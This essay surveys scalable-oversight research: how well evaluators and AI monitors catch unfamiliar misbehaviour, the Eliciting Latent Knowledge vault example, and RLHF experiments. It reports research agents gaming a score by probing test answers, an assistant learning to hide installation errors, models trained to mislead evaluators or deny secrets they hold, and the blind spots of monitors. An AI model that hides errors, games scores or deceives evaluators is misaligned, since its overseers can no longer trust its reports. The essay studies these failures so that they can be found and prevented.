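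The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and watching the score. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets. Even without these tricks, the search relies on a score computed from correct answers, which developers lack for questions outside the evaluators' range. Developers could choose a method on questions people can answer and then use it on the others, but they would then be trusting the method itself to generalize.

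### Monitors that meet new kinds of misbehaviour

AI monitors can replace some human evaluators. They don't get tired and can read every conversation, but they can also encounter cases unlike their training data. It is hard to measure how well commercial monitors handle such cases, because their developers have already trained them on most known kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations, checked that it excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, and tested the monitors on those seven. They called the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

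They set each monitor's threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the share of bad conversations that one monitor, built on the Gemma 2 9B model, caught alone and with two added detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Monitor alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
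| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar conversations. The figures show how little the ability to recognize one kind of misbehaviour may help with another. They aren't estimates of how much commercial monitors miss, because those monitors have been trained on far more kinds of failure. Insecure code is a slightly unfair test, because nothing in the training data indicated that bad code counts as unsafe. But a developer who hasn't thought of a failure can't set the monitor to look for it either.

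Several obvious remedies were of limited help. Training five monitors and taking their highest score did slightly worse than using one, because the five scores tended to move together. Larger monitors did better, but adding a detector to a small monitor helped at least as much as making the monitor twenty times larger. Feng and colleagues also trained monitors on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the last. This greatly improved detection of concealed tool use and scheming, compared with pooling the catches of monitors each trained on one extra kind, but it helped little with most of the others.

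The detectors can raise false alarms because unusual conversations are often harmless. The more sensitive of the two, combined with the monitor, flagged 98.4% of ordinary conversations after machine translation into Swahili. Giving it 20 harmless Swahili examples reduced this to 7.6% and left the catch rate about the same. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have verified that the flagged conversations are benign. Verifying the Swahili conversations requires someone who reads Swahili, but if the detector flags a microbial film, the engineers who have to verify it have never run one.

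## The view that people lack what the model knows

An engineer who has never run a microbial film can still understand the sentence "this film will stop working when the water gets cold". If the AI's internal state represents that fact, someone only has to tell her, and she can reject the proposal without twenty years of experience with films.

On this view, much of what looks like unfamiliarity is missing information. The waterworks table gives the unfamiliar treatment a fully informed rating, $H^*$, of 8. That is correct only if the model hasn't foreseen the winter failure either, or if the engineers would disregard a warning about it. If the model has foreseen the failure and the engineers would heed the warning, $H^*$ is about 3, and the error is a latent-knowledge gap. Such cases should become more common as models improve, because a system that can design a convincing film can probably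 also predict how the film will behave in winter.

Closing this gap would also help with the other problems. There would be fewer hidden errors for selection to find, and the engineers could correctly label cases they now get wrong, so less would depend on how a model generalizes. The task is then to make the model report its latent knowledge.

### The guarded diamond

This problem takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

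Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because the owner can't operate them well enough. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos without having to understand the actions. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good.

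But some action sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video still looks perfect. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't want to rely on this, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and because the owner would be adding cameras to protect the diamond from her own security system.

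The predictor must have worked out the tampering to get the video right. If the camera will show a diamond only because of the picture, a predictor that missed the picture would have predicted an empty pedestal. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even if she never learned how the theft worked.

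### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in that training. A direct translator looks up the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and puts them into human terms. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

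| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: diamond there? | Human simulator: diamond there? | Label people can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens clumsily and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the video perfectly and takes it | No | Yes | None that is reliable |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, which training can't include because nobody can label it correctly. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the one between the coin and the end of the level. Labelling mistakes would favor the human simulator. If people mislabel one case in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches every label, while the direct translator is penalized for answering that case correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they consider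 them easier to handle. For example, a developer could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong.

To make "looking up the facts" precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's many variables. Real neural networks are messier, but they argue that a method that fails in this tidy case can't be trusted to work for every internal structure a model might have.

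### Asking the person who planned the theft

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case that defeats it. One strategy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then states what really happened.

Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera software that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around 9. A viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator supplies the correct label, so a reporter that simulates the viewer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right, as the builder wanted.

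The breaker replies with a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can with human concepts instead of imitating one distracted viewer. It checks weakness number 9 along with the others, and its answer matches the operator's label. In the breaker's scenario, the simulator misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The labels therefore no longer favour the translator.

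After training, the AI finds an attack that uses a fact about transistors no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory. The better simulator still reasons only with human concepts, so it reports that the diamond is safe. The direct translator would have reported the theft, but training may not have produced one.

AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, which would extend the range of correct labels. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest, and still find a counterexample to this approach. Training a network to predict well may take much less computing power than discovering the same knowledge in a form people can follow, so a developer with limited computing power might never be able to teach the operator everything the model knows.

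"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning and a translator doesn't. But that model has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like human ones. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

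These counterexamples show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, which is weaker than showing that it will fail. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that honest reporting might be easy in practice, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### Questions with clear answers

A counterexample counts in this game only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of the problem and limit themselves to it. Narrow questions are "already meaningful to the human", and their answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening.

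They illustrate the boundary with people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma, they say they would intuitively like it to answer yes, because something real produces the pattern that these people call miasma. But they wouldn't count a "no" as a compelling failure. The human concept isn't rich enough to make the question clear, and they regard deciding what the AI should say as a philosophical problem.

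One comment under the 2021 report separates two problems that can leave a labeller without a good answer. She may be unable to see the state of the world, as when a picture covers the camera lens, or the state of the world may not settle the question as she understands it. For example, engineers at a water plant that uses chlorine take "disinfected" to mean that the chlorine has killed the microbes. A treatment that uses a living film instead might leave many harmless microbes in the water by design. Even with a complete list of the organisms in the pipes, the engineers might not know whether to call that water disinfected.

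This second problem is close to human-side shift, because a concept that worked on familiar cases fails on a new one. A reporter can't solve it, since the predictor may contain no fact for the reporter to translate, and restricting elicitation to narrow questions excludes the problem. Human-side shift also affects questions with clear answers, such as whether the film will survive the winter. Narrow elicitation could fix many errors on those questions if the model has the answer and the engineers use it sensibly.

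### Leaving the hard judgements for later

Christiano and colleagues think the narrow version may be enough, because if AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, people can "defer all the hard questions about 'what do we want?' to our future selves".

They sketch how that could guide an AI's decisions. You consider the versions of yourself that might exist tomorrow, without judging the distant future. You ask the AI plain questions about them (did they eat, did anyone hurt them, are they really people and not moving pictures?) and choose the one you would most trust to decide next. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would approve of.

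This is a clever answer to Dai's worry because nobody has to judge anything very far from their own experience. Today's engineers would only have to judge which of tomorrow's engineers seem to be in good shape, not what to do about an accidentally evolved civilization. But the plan assumes that the people in the chain are basically reasonable, and small mistakes can accumulate. If each daily handover has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that nobody later corrects, the chance of at least one such mistake over thirty years is about two in three. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow.

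An appendix to their report, under the heading "Humans going crazy off distribution", describes human-side shift directly. In its example, a slightly different atmosphere drives people mad so slowly that an observer can't tell. The plan's defence against manipulation makes this worse. To catch an advertiser who has subtly changed someone's values, the AI compares many possible versions of that person in worlds that look equally good, and distrusts a conclusion that only one unusual version reaches. But most possible atmospheres would drive people mad, so the sane version would be the unusual one and the AI would distrust its conclusions.

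Their suggested remedy is for the AI to keep people, where possible, in the conditions they are adapted to, and to change things slowly when it isn't sure. They "don't regard this as a problem with alignment per se" and class it as a general challenge of fast technological change. Dai might well agree with their description but not with that classification, because he expected AI itself to speed up the change. They don't claim that a truthful reporter would solve the problem.

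### Ratings based on a partial view

The vault is an imagined case. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved what ordinary RLHF does when the AI can see the whole situation and its evaluators can't. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. An evaluator sees only some observations of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about which events could have produced them. The rating is the average true value under that belief:

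$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \text{average of } G(s') \text{ over the events } s' \text{ the evaluator thinks possible}$$

With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF trains the policy to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error message, because the user dislikes hidden errors. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried (total value 1) or that it hid a failure (total value −5), and so rates the log at −2. The user rates an openly reported failure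 at −4. The user therefore rates a hidden failure two points higher than a reported one, although it is actually worth one point less.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average value | Average value as rated |
|---|---|---|
| tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF produces a policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and that the evaluator overestimates it by more. At these values, RLHF favours honest reporting only if the user thinks a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of hiding a failure. In simulations with an artificial user, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

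More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose that CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is the best choice, worth 1 point, but the user rates it at −4.4. The user rates trying openly at −2.5, its true value, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but actually does worse. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't look best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

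The proof assumes that an evaluator who saw everything would rate everything correctly, so $V - H^*$ in the notation of the waterworks table is zero by construction, much as $V - H$ was in the 2022 experiments on over-optimization. The theorem shows how missing information produces bad behaviour, but it can't show that missing information is the main source of error.

The example may also involve distribution shift. The user thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. Once the assistant has learned to hide errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure, so the user's belief is out of date. Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy would disappear if the user knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Evaluators may therefore lack knowledge of how the AI now behaves, as well as facts about the particular case.

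### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If developers knew what evaluators believed when they gave each rating, they could interpret the ratings better. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy. Accounting for the artificial user's beliefs produced the best policy in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

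The failure occurs because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only their average value, which is 10. A value of 10 for each case fits the ratings, but so does −90 for success with error messages on and 110 for success with them off. A policy trained on the second pair of values would always switch error messages off, and more feedback of this kind cannot rule those values out.

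*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the earlier theory to evaluators who can see everything the AI did and still misjudge it. It separates three obstacles to good feedback. Evaluators may not see everything the AI did. They may see it all but lack the competence to judge it, as with a difficult mathematical proof. Or they may judge every feature correctly but be unable to turn their own values into a number. The lack of competence falls under $V - H^*$, so this theory is closer to human-side shift than the earlier one.

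In one of their examples, a reviewer doesn't notice a security hole that is in plain view in computer code. To use invented numbers, suppose she gives clean, working programs 5 points and deducts 10 for any hole she notices. Two working programs each contain a hole. She notices one and gives that program −5, but misses the other and gives it 5. A reward model that treats these as two ratings of the same kind of program averages them to zero, so it learns that a hole lowers a program's value by only 5 points. A developer who knows that she missed the second hole can correct this without making her any better at finding holes. Both ratings then fit a deduction of 10, and the second program's true value is −5.

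But if she misses every security hole, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them. A reward function that rewards security holes then fits her feedback as well as the right one does. An unfamiliar kind of flaw could easily go unnoticed every time.

The method also needs someone to know what the reviewer missed. Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate model of evaluators' beliefs from the internal representations of large pretrained models. This model wouldn't have to match people's real concepts exactly, as long as it could express every combination of values and ratings that those concepts allow. The work is entirely theoretical so far. It also assumes that people care about a fixed set of features and place a fixed value on each, so it has no obvious way to handle the engineers' trouble with the word "disinfected".

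### Getting models to tell

Researchers have also tested ways of extracting knowledge that models withhold. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One, for example, writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, the auditor, then tries to guess the secret using techniques that either examine the first model's internals or use only its text. The most effective techniques for all three families were based on prefilling, in which the auditor supplies the opening words of an answer and lets the model continue.

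The experimenters had planted the secrets, so they knew every answer and could score the auditor. But planting the secrets also limits how far the result applies to secrets that nobody planted. A model that has just learned to deny one fact may hide it less deeply than a model would hide something its whole training had rewarded it for concealing.

Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoids planted secrets by studying Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and suppress it. Three techniques increased truthful answers most reliably:

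- sampling text without the usual chat formatting;
- showing the model a few example answers first;
- fine-tuning it on general honesty data.

The strongest of the techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

To detect lies, Cywiński asked the censored model to classify its own answers, which worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were an alternative that needed less compute. Here they were trained on unrelated data. Honesty training and probes both carried over to topics they weren't trained on, which is encouraging because developers would need the same kind of transfer for questions they can't label. But here too the experimenters knew the answers. The facts about Tiananmen are public, and the models presumably learned them from text that people wrote.

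These tests can't distinguish the two reporters. A model that gives the true account of the protests could be translating what it represents about the world, or it could be simulating a well-informed person who isn't subject to censorship. In the attack on the transistors, by contrast, there is no informed person to simulate. So the results are good evidence that developers can often get a model to state facts that people know and the model has learned to suppress, but weak evidence about facts that only the model has worked out. Testing those would require questions that experimenters can't answer at the time but whose answers they can check later.

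## Do evaluators err when nothing has been optimized against them?

Suppose the engineers at the waterworks receive one unselected proposal for a microbial film from a model never trained on anyone's ratings. If optimization is the whole problem, they should judge it about as accurately as they would one random proposal for a chlorine plant. If people judge reliably only within a limited range, the engineers should judge the film proposal less accurately.

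A high error rate alone doesn't show which prediction is right, because they differ over whether evaluators make more errors on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Suppose the engineers approve 10% of bad chlorine proposals. On the optimization view, they will also approve about 10% of bad film proposals, while on the limited-range view they might approve 40%. If they approve 40% of both, they are poor evaluators, but unfamiliarity isn't the reason. The comparison should cover only bad proposals. An untrained model probably writes more bad proposals about films than about chlorine, which would lead to more mistaken approvals even if the engineers judged both topics equally well.

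### Checking easy and hard answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues provide evidence on how well people check answers of varying difficulty. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. The newest models date from 2023, so the results about the models are dated, but people's ability to check answers has presumably changed less.

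One group of participants helped place the questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. In a second study, people marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake and the models' own errors were both rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams. People could tell which questions were hard, and the models made more errors on those, but people didn't reject more of the answers to them.

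The scale measures how hard a question is to answer, which can differ from how hard an answer is to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 96.78, but anyone shown the answer "acknowledgements" can check it by crossing off the letters.

Difficulty also differs from unfamiliarity. Adding two fifty-digit numbers is much harder than adding 3 and 7, but it is the same kind of task. The geography questions came closer to varying familiarity, because they were harder when the city was less well known. One asks for the most populous city within 39 km of Akil. But a participant who gets this wrong because they have never heard of Akil is missing a fact that a good map would supply, so the error is not human-side shift.

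The answers also weren't strictly unselected, because developers had already trained some of the models on human feedback, although nobody picked the most convincing of several drafts. Most participants were non-experts. The study is good evidence that ordinary people often accept wrong answers and don't become suspicious enough as questions get harder, but it can't show whether unfamiliarity makes them worse at judging answers.

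### Guessing what else a model can do

People also extrapolate from a few answers to decide where else they can trust a system. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of this across 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

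For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's confidence that it would get the other right. When their confidence did change, it followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, could partly predict. Some of these patterns would make sense for judging a person. Somebody who can work out how household spending responds to income can almost certainly do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, an open model of the time, did the first and failed at the second. It also worked out where one player ended up after a series of position swaps in a football match, but failed on a nearly identical question about a teammate. In both cases, participants who saw the model's correct answer had become more confident that it would get the other question right.

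This looks like human-side shift, because people apply expectations they formed about other people to a new kind of system, and nobody chose the answers to mislead them. But the study didn't test how well participants extrapolate about something familiar, such as another person's abilities, so it can't show how much worse they are at predicting models. A single answer also gives them very little to go on.

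Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be a person's belief that it will be right. Each question earns

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

and the researchers rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. A large $\alpha$ gives more weight to doubting the model where it fails, which suits decisions where mistakes are costly. With $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, which represents a person who would use the model only when 99% sure, it had the lowest, 0.379. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

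The reversal is small, because the highest score at $\alpha = 99$ was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a far weaker model. At that setting, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so on average people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models failed. The comparison also relied on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs and only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The result is stronger evidence that people don't foresee the failures of any of these models than that they misjudge larger models more.

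### The same task before and after training

Researchers can measure what optimization adds by comparing how well people judge a model's answers before and after training it to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using samples of 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems.

In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The researchers had used a trial round to remove careless or overly trusting candidates, and they paid evaluators more for correct decisions.

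The starting models had learned only to imitate existing arguments or programs. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning against stand-ins for the evaluators. For reading, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general chat preferences. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and these were simple. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

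| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | All judgements mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved many more of their wrong outputs. The comparison of approval rates is fair because it covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

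Before models were trained for approval, evaluators approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs, roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the rates after training. These earlier rates matter as much as the rise, because they estimate the error that would remain without that training. They count against any version of the optimization view in which people judge unselected output well.

At least in the reading task, the evaluators' initial errors aren't evidence for a limited range either, because evaluators probably made most of them through haste. They had three minutes for each question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most readers around a quarter of an hour. The task itself was familiar, since most of the evaluators described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. People can clearly answer these questions, because the correct answers came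 from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit.

Unfamiliarity may account for some of the rise after training. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators already tended to write a few simple tests before the training, which taught the model to produce wrong programs that pass such tests.

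Lower effort doesn't explain the rise. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of the stand-ins, and those models misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the 2026 critique changes

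In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found problems with the training. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

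Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though reward hacking was still absent. The change of model or the revised prompts must therefore have mattered too, because shortened passages alone don't explain the original result.

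They report that the first author of the 2024 study defended leaving out the passages as a deliberate way to simulate evaluators with limited information. Such evaluators are reasonable to study, but the omission makes the result less informative about developers who give their models the whole text.

The critique leaves the after-training figures for reading as weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a better-run process might have produced a more accurate model instead of a more misleading one. The before-training figures still come from real people checking real outputs, though the model had seen little of the passage and must often have invented its evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of that model's prompts had been cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code.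 The rise in the programming task is therefore the better remaining evidence that training can make people's judgement worse, but it comes from only ten evaluators.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes mathematically how preference training and best-of-$N$ selection change how often a model endorses a user's false belief. It analyzes what models produce, so measuring people's error rates would still require experiments like the one above.

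### Steering people on purpose

An adversary may be able to influence people's decisions even on familiar questions. Researchers have fitted neural networks to records of people's choices and used them to train automated opponents. In simple laboratory tasks about choosing actions, holding back a response and making social decisions, the opponents steered people's choices towards a target pattern. Other experiments used a model of how people use explanations to alter the ones that accompanied an AI's recommendations. The changes moved people's decisions in the intended direction, often without people noticing anything odd.

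These results support Dai's suspicion that people have weak spots a machine can learn to find, but they don't show that people are as fragile as image classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, small changes designed to fool machines also influenced how people saw the images, but affected machines far more. This fits Shah's objection that the analogy between people and machine-learning models is weaker than it seems.

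Conversation gives an adversary more ways to influence someone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

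The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

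Policy questions often have no correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily an error. The near-zero correlation is closer to a measure of error, and it arose in conversations about public policy, a subject familiar to most adults. This suggests that a persuader can overwhelm people's checking even on fairly familiar subjects. Familiarity therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement, which makes it harder to know where an evaluator stops being reliable.

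Familiarity with the issue may play a role, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, and people who know more about politics differ in many other ways. The figures also compare the AI's influence with that of human persuaders, so they don't show how often either group would have been wrong without any persuasion.

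Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An evaluator who gives a rating straight after reading an argument would be under the larger effect, and the training process would record the rating before the effect wore off.

### Three things that look like unfamiliarity

People can make more errors on unfamiliar questions because these questions are often harder, because they take longer to think through and people rush, and because some people give up and guess. A researcher who simply compared error rates on chlorine plants and microbial films would be measuring all of these effects at once.

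Time limits are the easiest of the three to test, because a researcher can remove them. If evaluators given an hour judge films as accurately as they judge chlorine plants, the time limit caused the original gap. Removing the limit would probably improve accuracy on the reading task, since untimed readers supplied its answer key. Paying evaluators for accuracy can similarly reduce some of the laziness, though it can't help someone who is already trying hard.

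People may also give ratings without having any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or made up a preference on the spot from the context. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most for alignment. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

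This could easily be mistaken for human-side shift. Rewording the question, as in the test with the suspended program, would expose some of these answers. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned systematically in one direction, so averaging over more raters wouldn't remove it. For pure value questions, there may even be no difference between having no genuine opinion and human-side shift. If Dai is right that values are undefined outside a limited region, people outside that region would have no genuine opinion.

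### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher can hold difficulty fixed by changing the people instead of the questions. Suppose she invents two kinds of machine, A and B, each with its own rules. Half the participants practise judging designs for A and half practise on B, with feedback on every answer. Everyone then judges new designs for both. Each new design is for a kind of machine that one group has practised on and the other hasn't, so its difficulty affects both sides of the comparison equally. Everyone has the full rules for both machines, as much time as they like, and a bonus for correct answers.

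Some of the designs are single random drafts from a model that has had no training on approval. Others are the highest-rated of a hundred drafts, according to a reward model trained on the participants' ratings. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of bad designs that people approve:

| Participants | Single random draft | Best-rated of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on this kind of machine | 15% | 30% |
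| Practised on the other kind | 35% | 60% |

The 20-point difference in the first column is human-side shift. Selection adds 15 points on familiar questions, as the first row shows, and 25 points on unfamiliar ones, so 10 points arise only when the two problems occur together. If optimization were the whole problem, both entries in the first column would be about the same, and the entries within each row would be about the same if the whole problem were unfamiliarity.

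Only about 70 judgements of bad designs in each cell would be needed to detect a 20-point difference four times out of five, if they were independent. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more. The researcher could also give some participants a time limit to see whether haste hurts their judgement more on the unfamiliar machine.

None of the experiments described here has this design. Zhou and colleagues varied how hard the questions were, Wen and colleagues varied the model's training, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied who did the persuading. Evidence is therefore missing for the first column of the table, where the two views make different predictions.

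Even this experiment would test people only slightly outside their range. The machine's new rules would be much like the old ones, so participants could probably reason their way through them, as Shah would expect. Testing people further outside their range would be more informative, but practice with feedback requires somebody who knows the answers. Somebody could know them for microbial films after a few winters, but not for a computer game that has evolved its own inhabitants.

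## Does telling evaluators what the model knows repair their judgement?

Suppose the AI warns the engineers in time that its microbial film will stop working when the water gets cold. If they lacked only information, they should now judge films as well as they judge chlorine plants. If they still approve a larger share of bad films than of bad chlorine plants, and the two kinds of plant are equally hard to judge, the remaining difference is human-side shift.

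An engineer could pass this test without judging the proposal herself, though. "The film will stop working" is almost a verdict, so she might reject the proposal just because she trusts the AI. That does no harm while the AI is honest and right, but a rating based only on trust in the AI can't expose its mistakes. Researchers therefore usually give people information from a source that may be wrong or has instructions to mislead them, and measure how often they still reach the right answer.

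### Supplying a text the judge can't read

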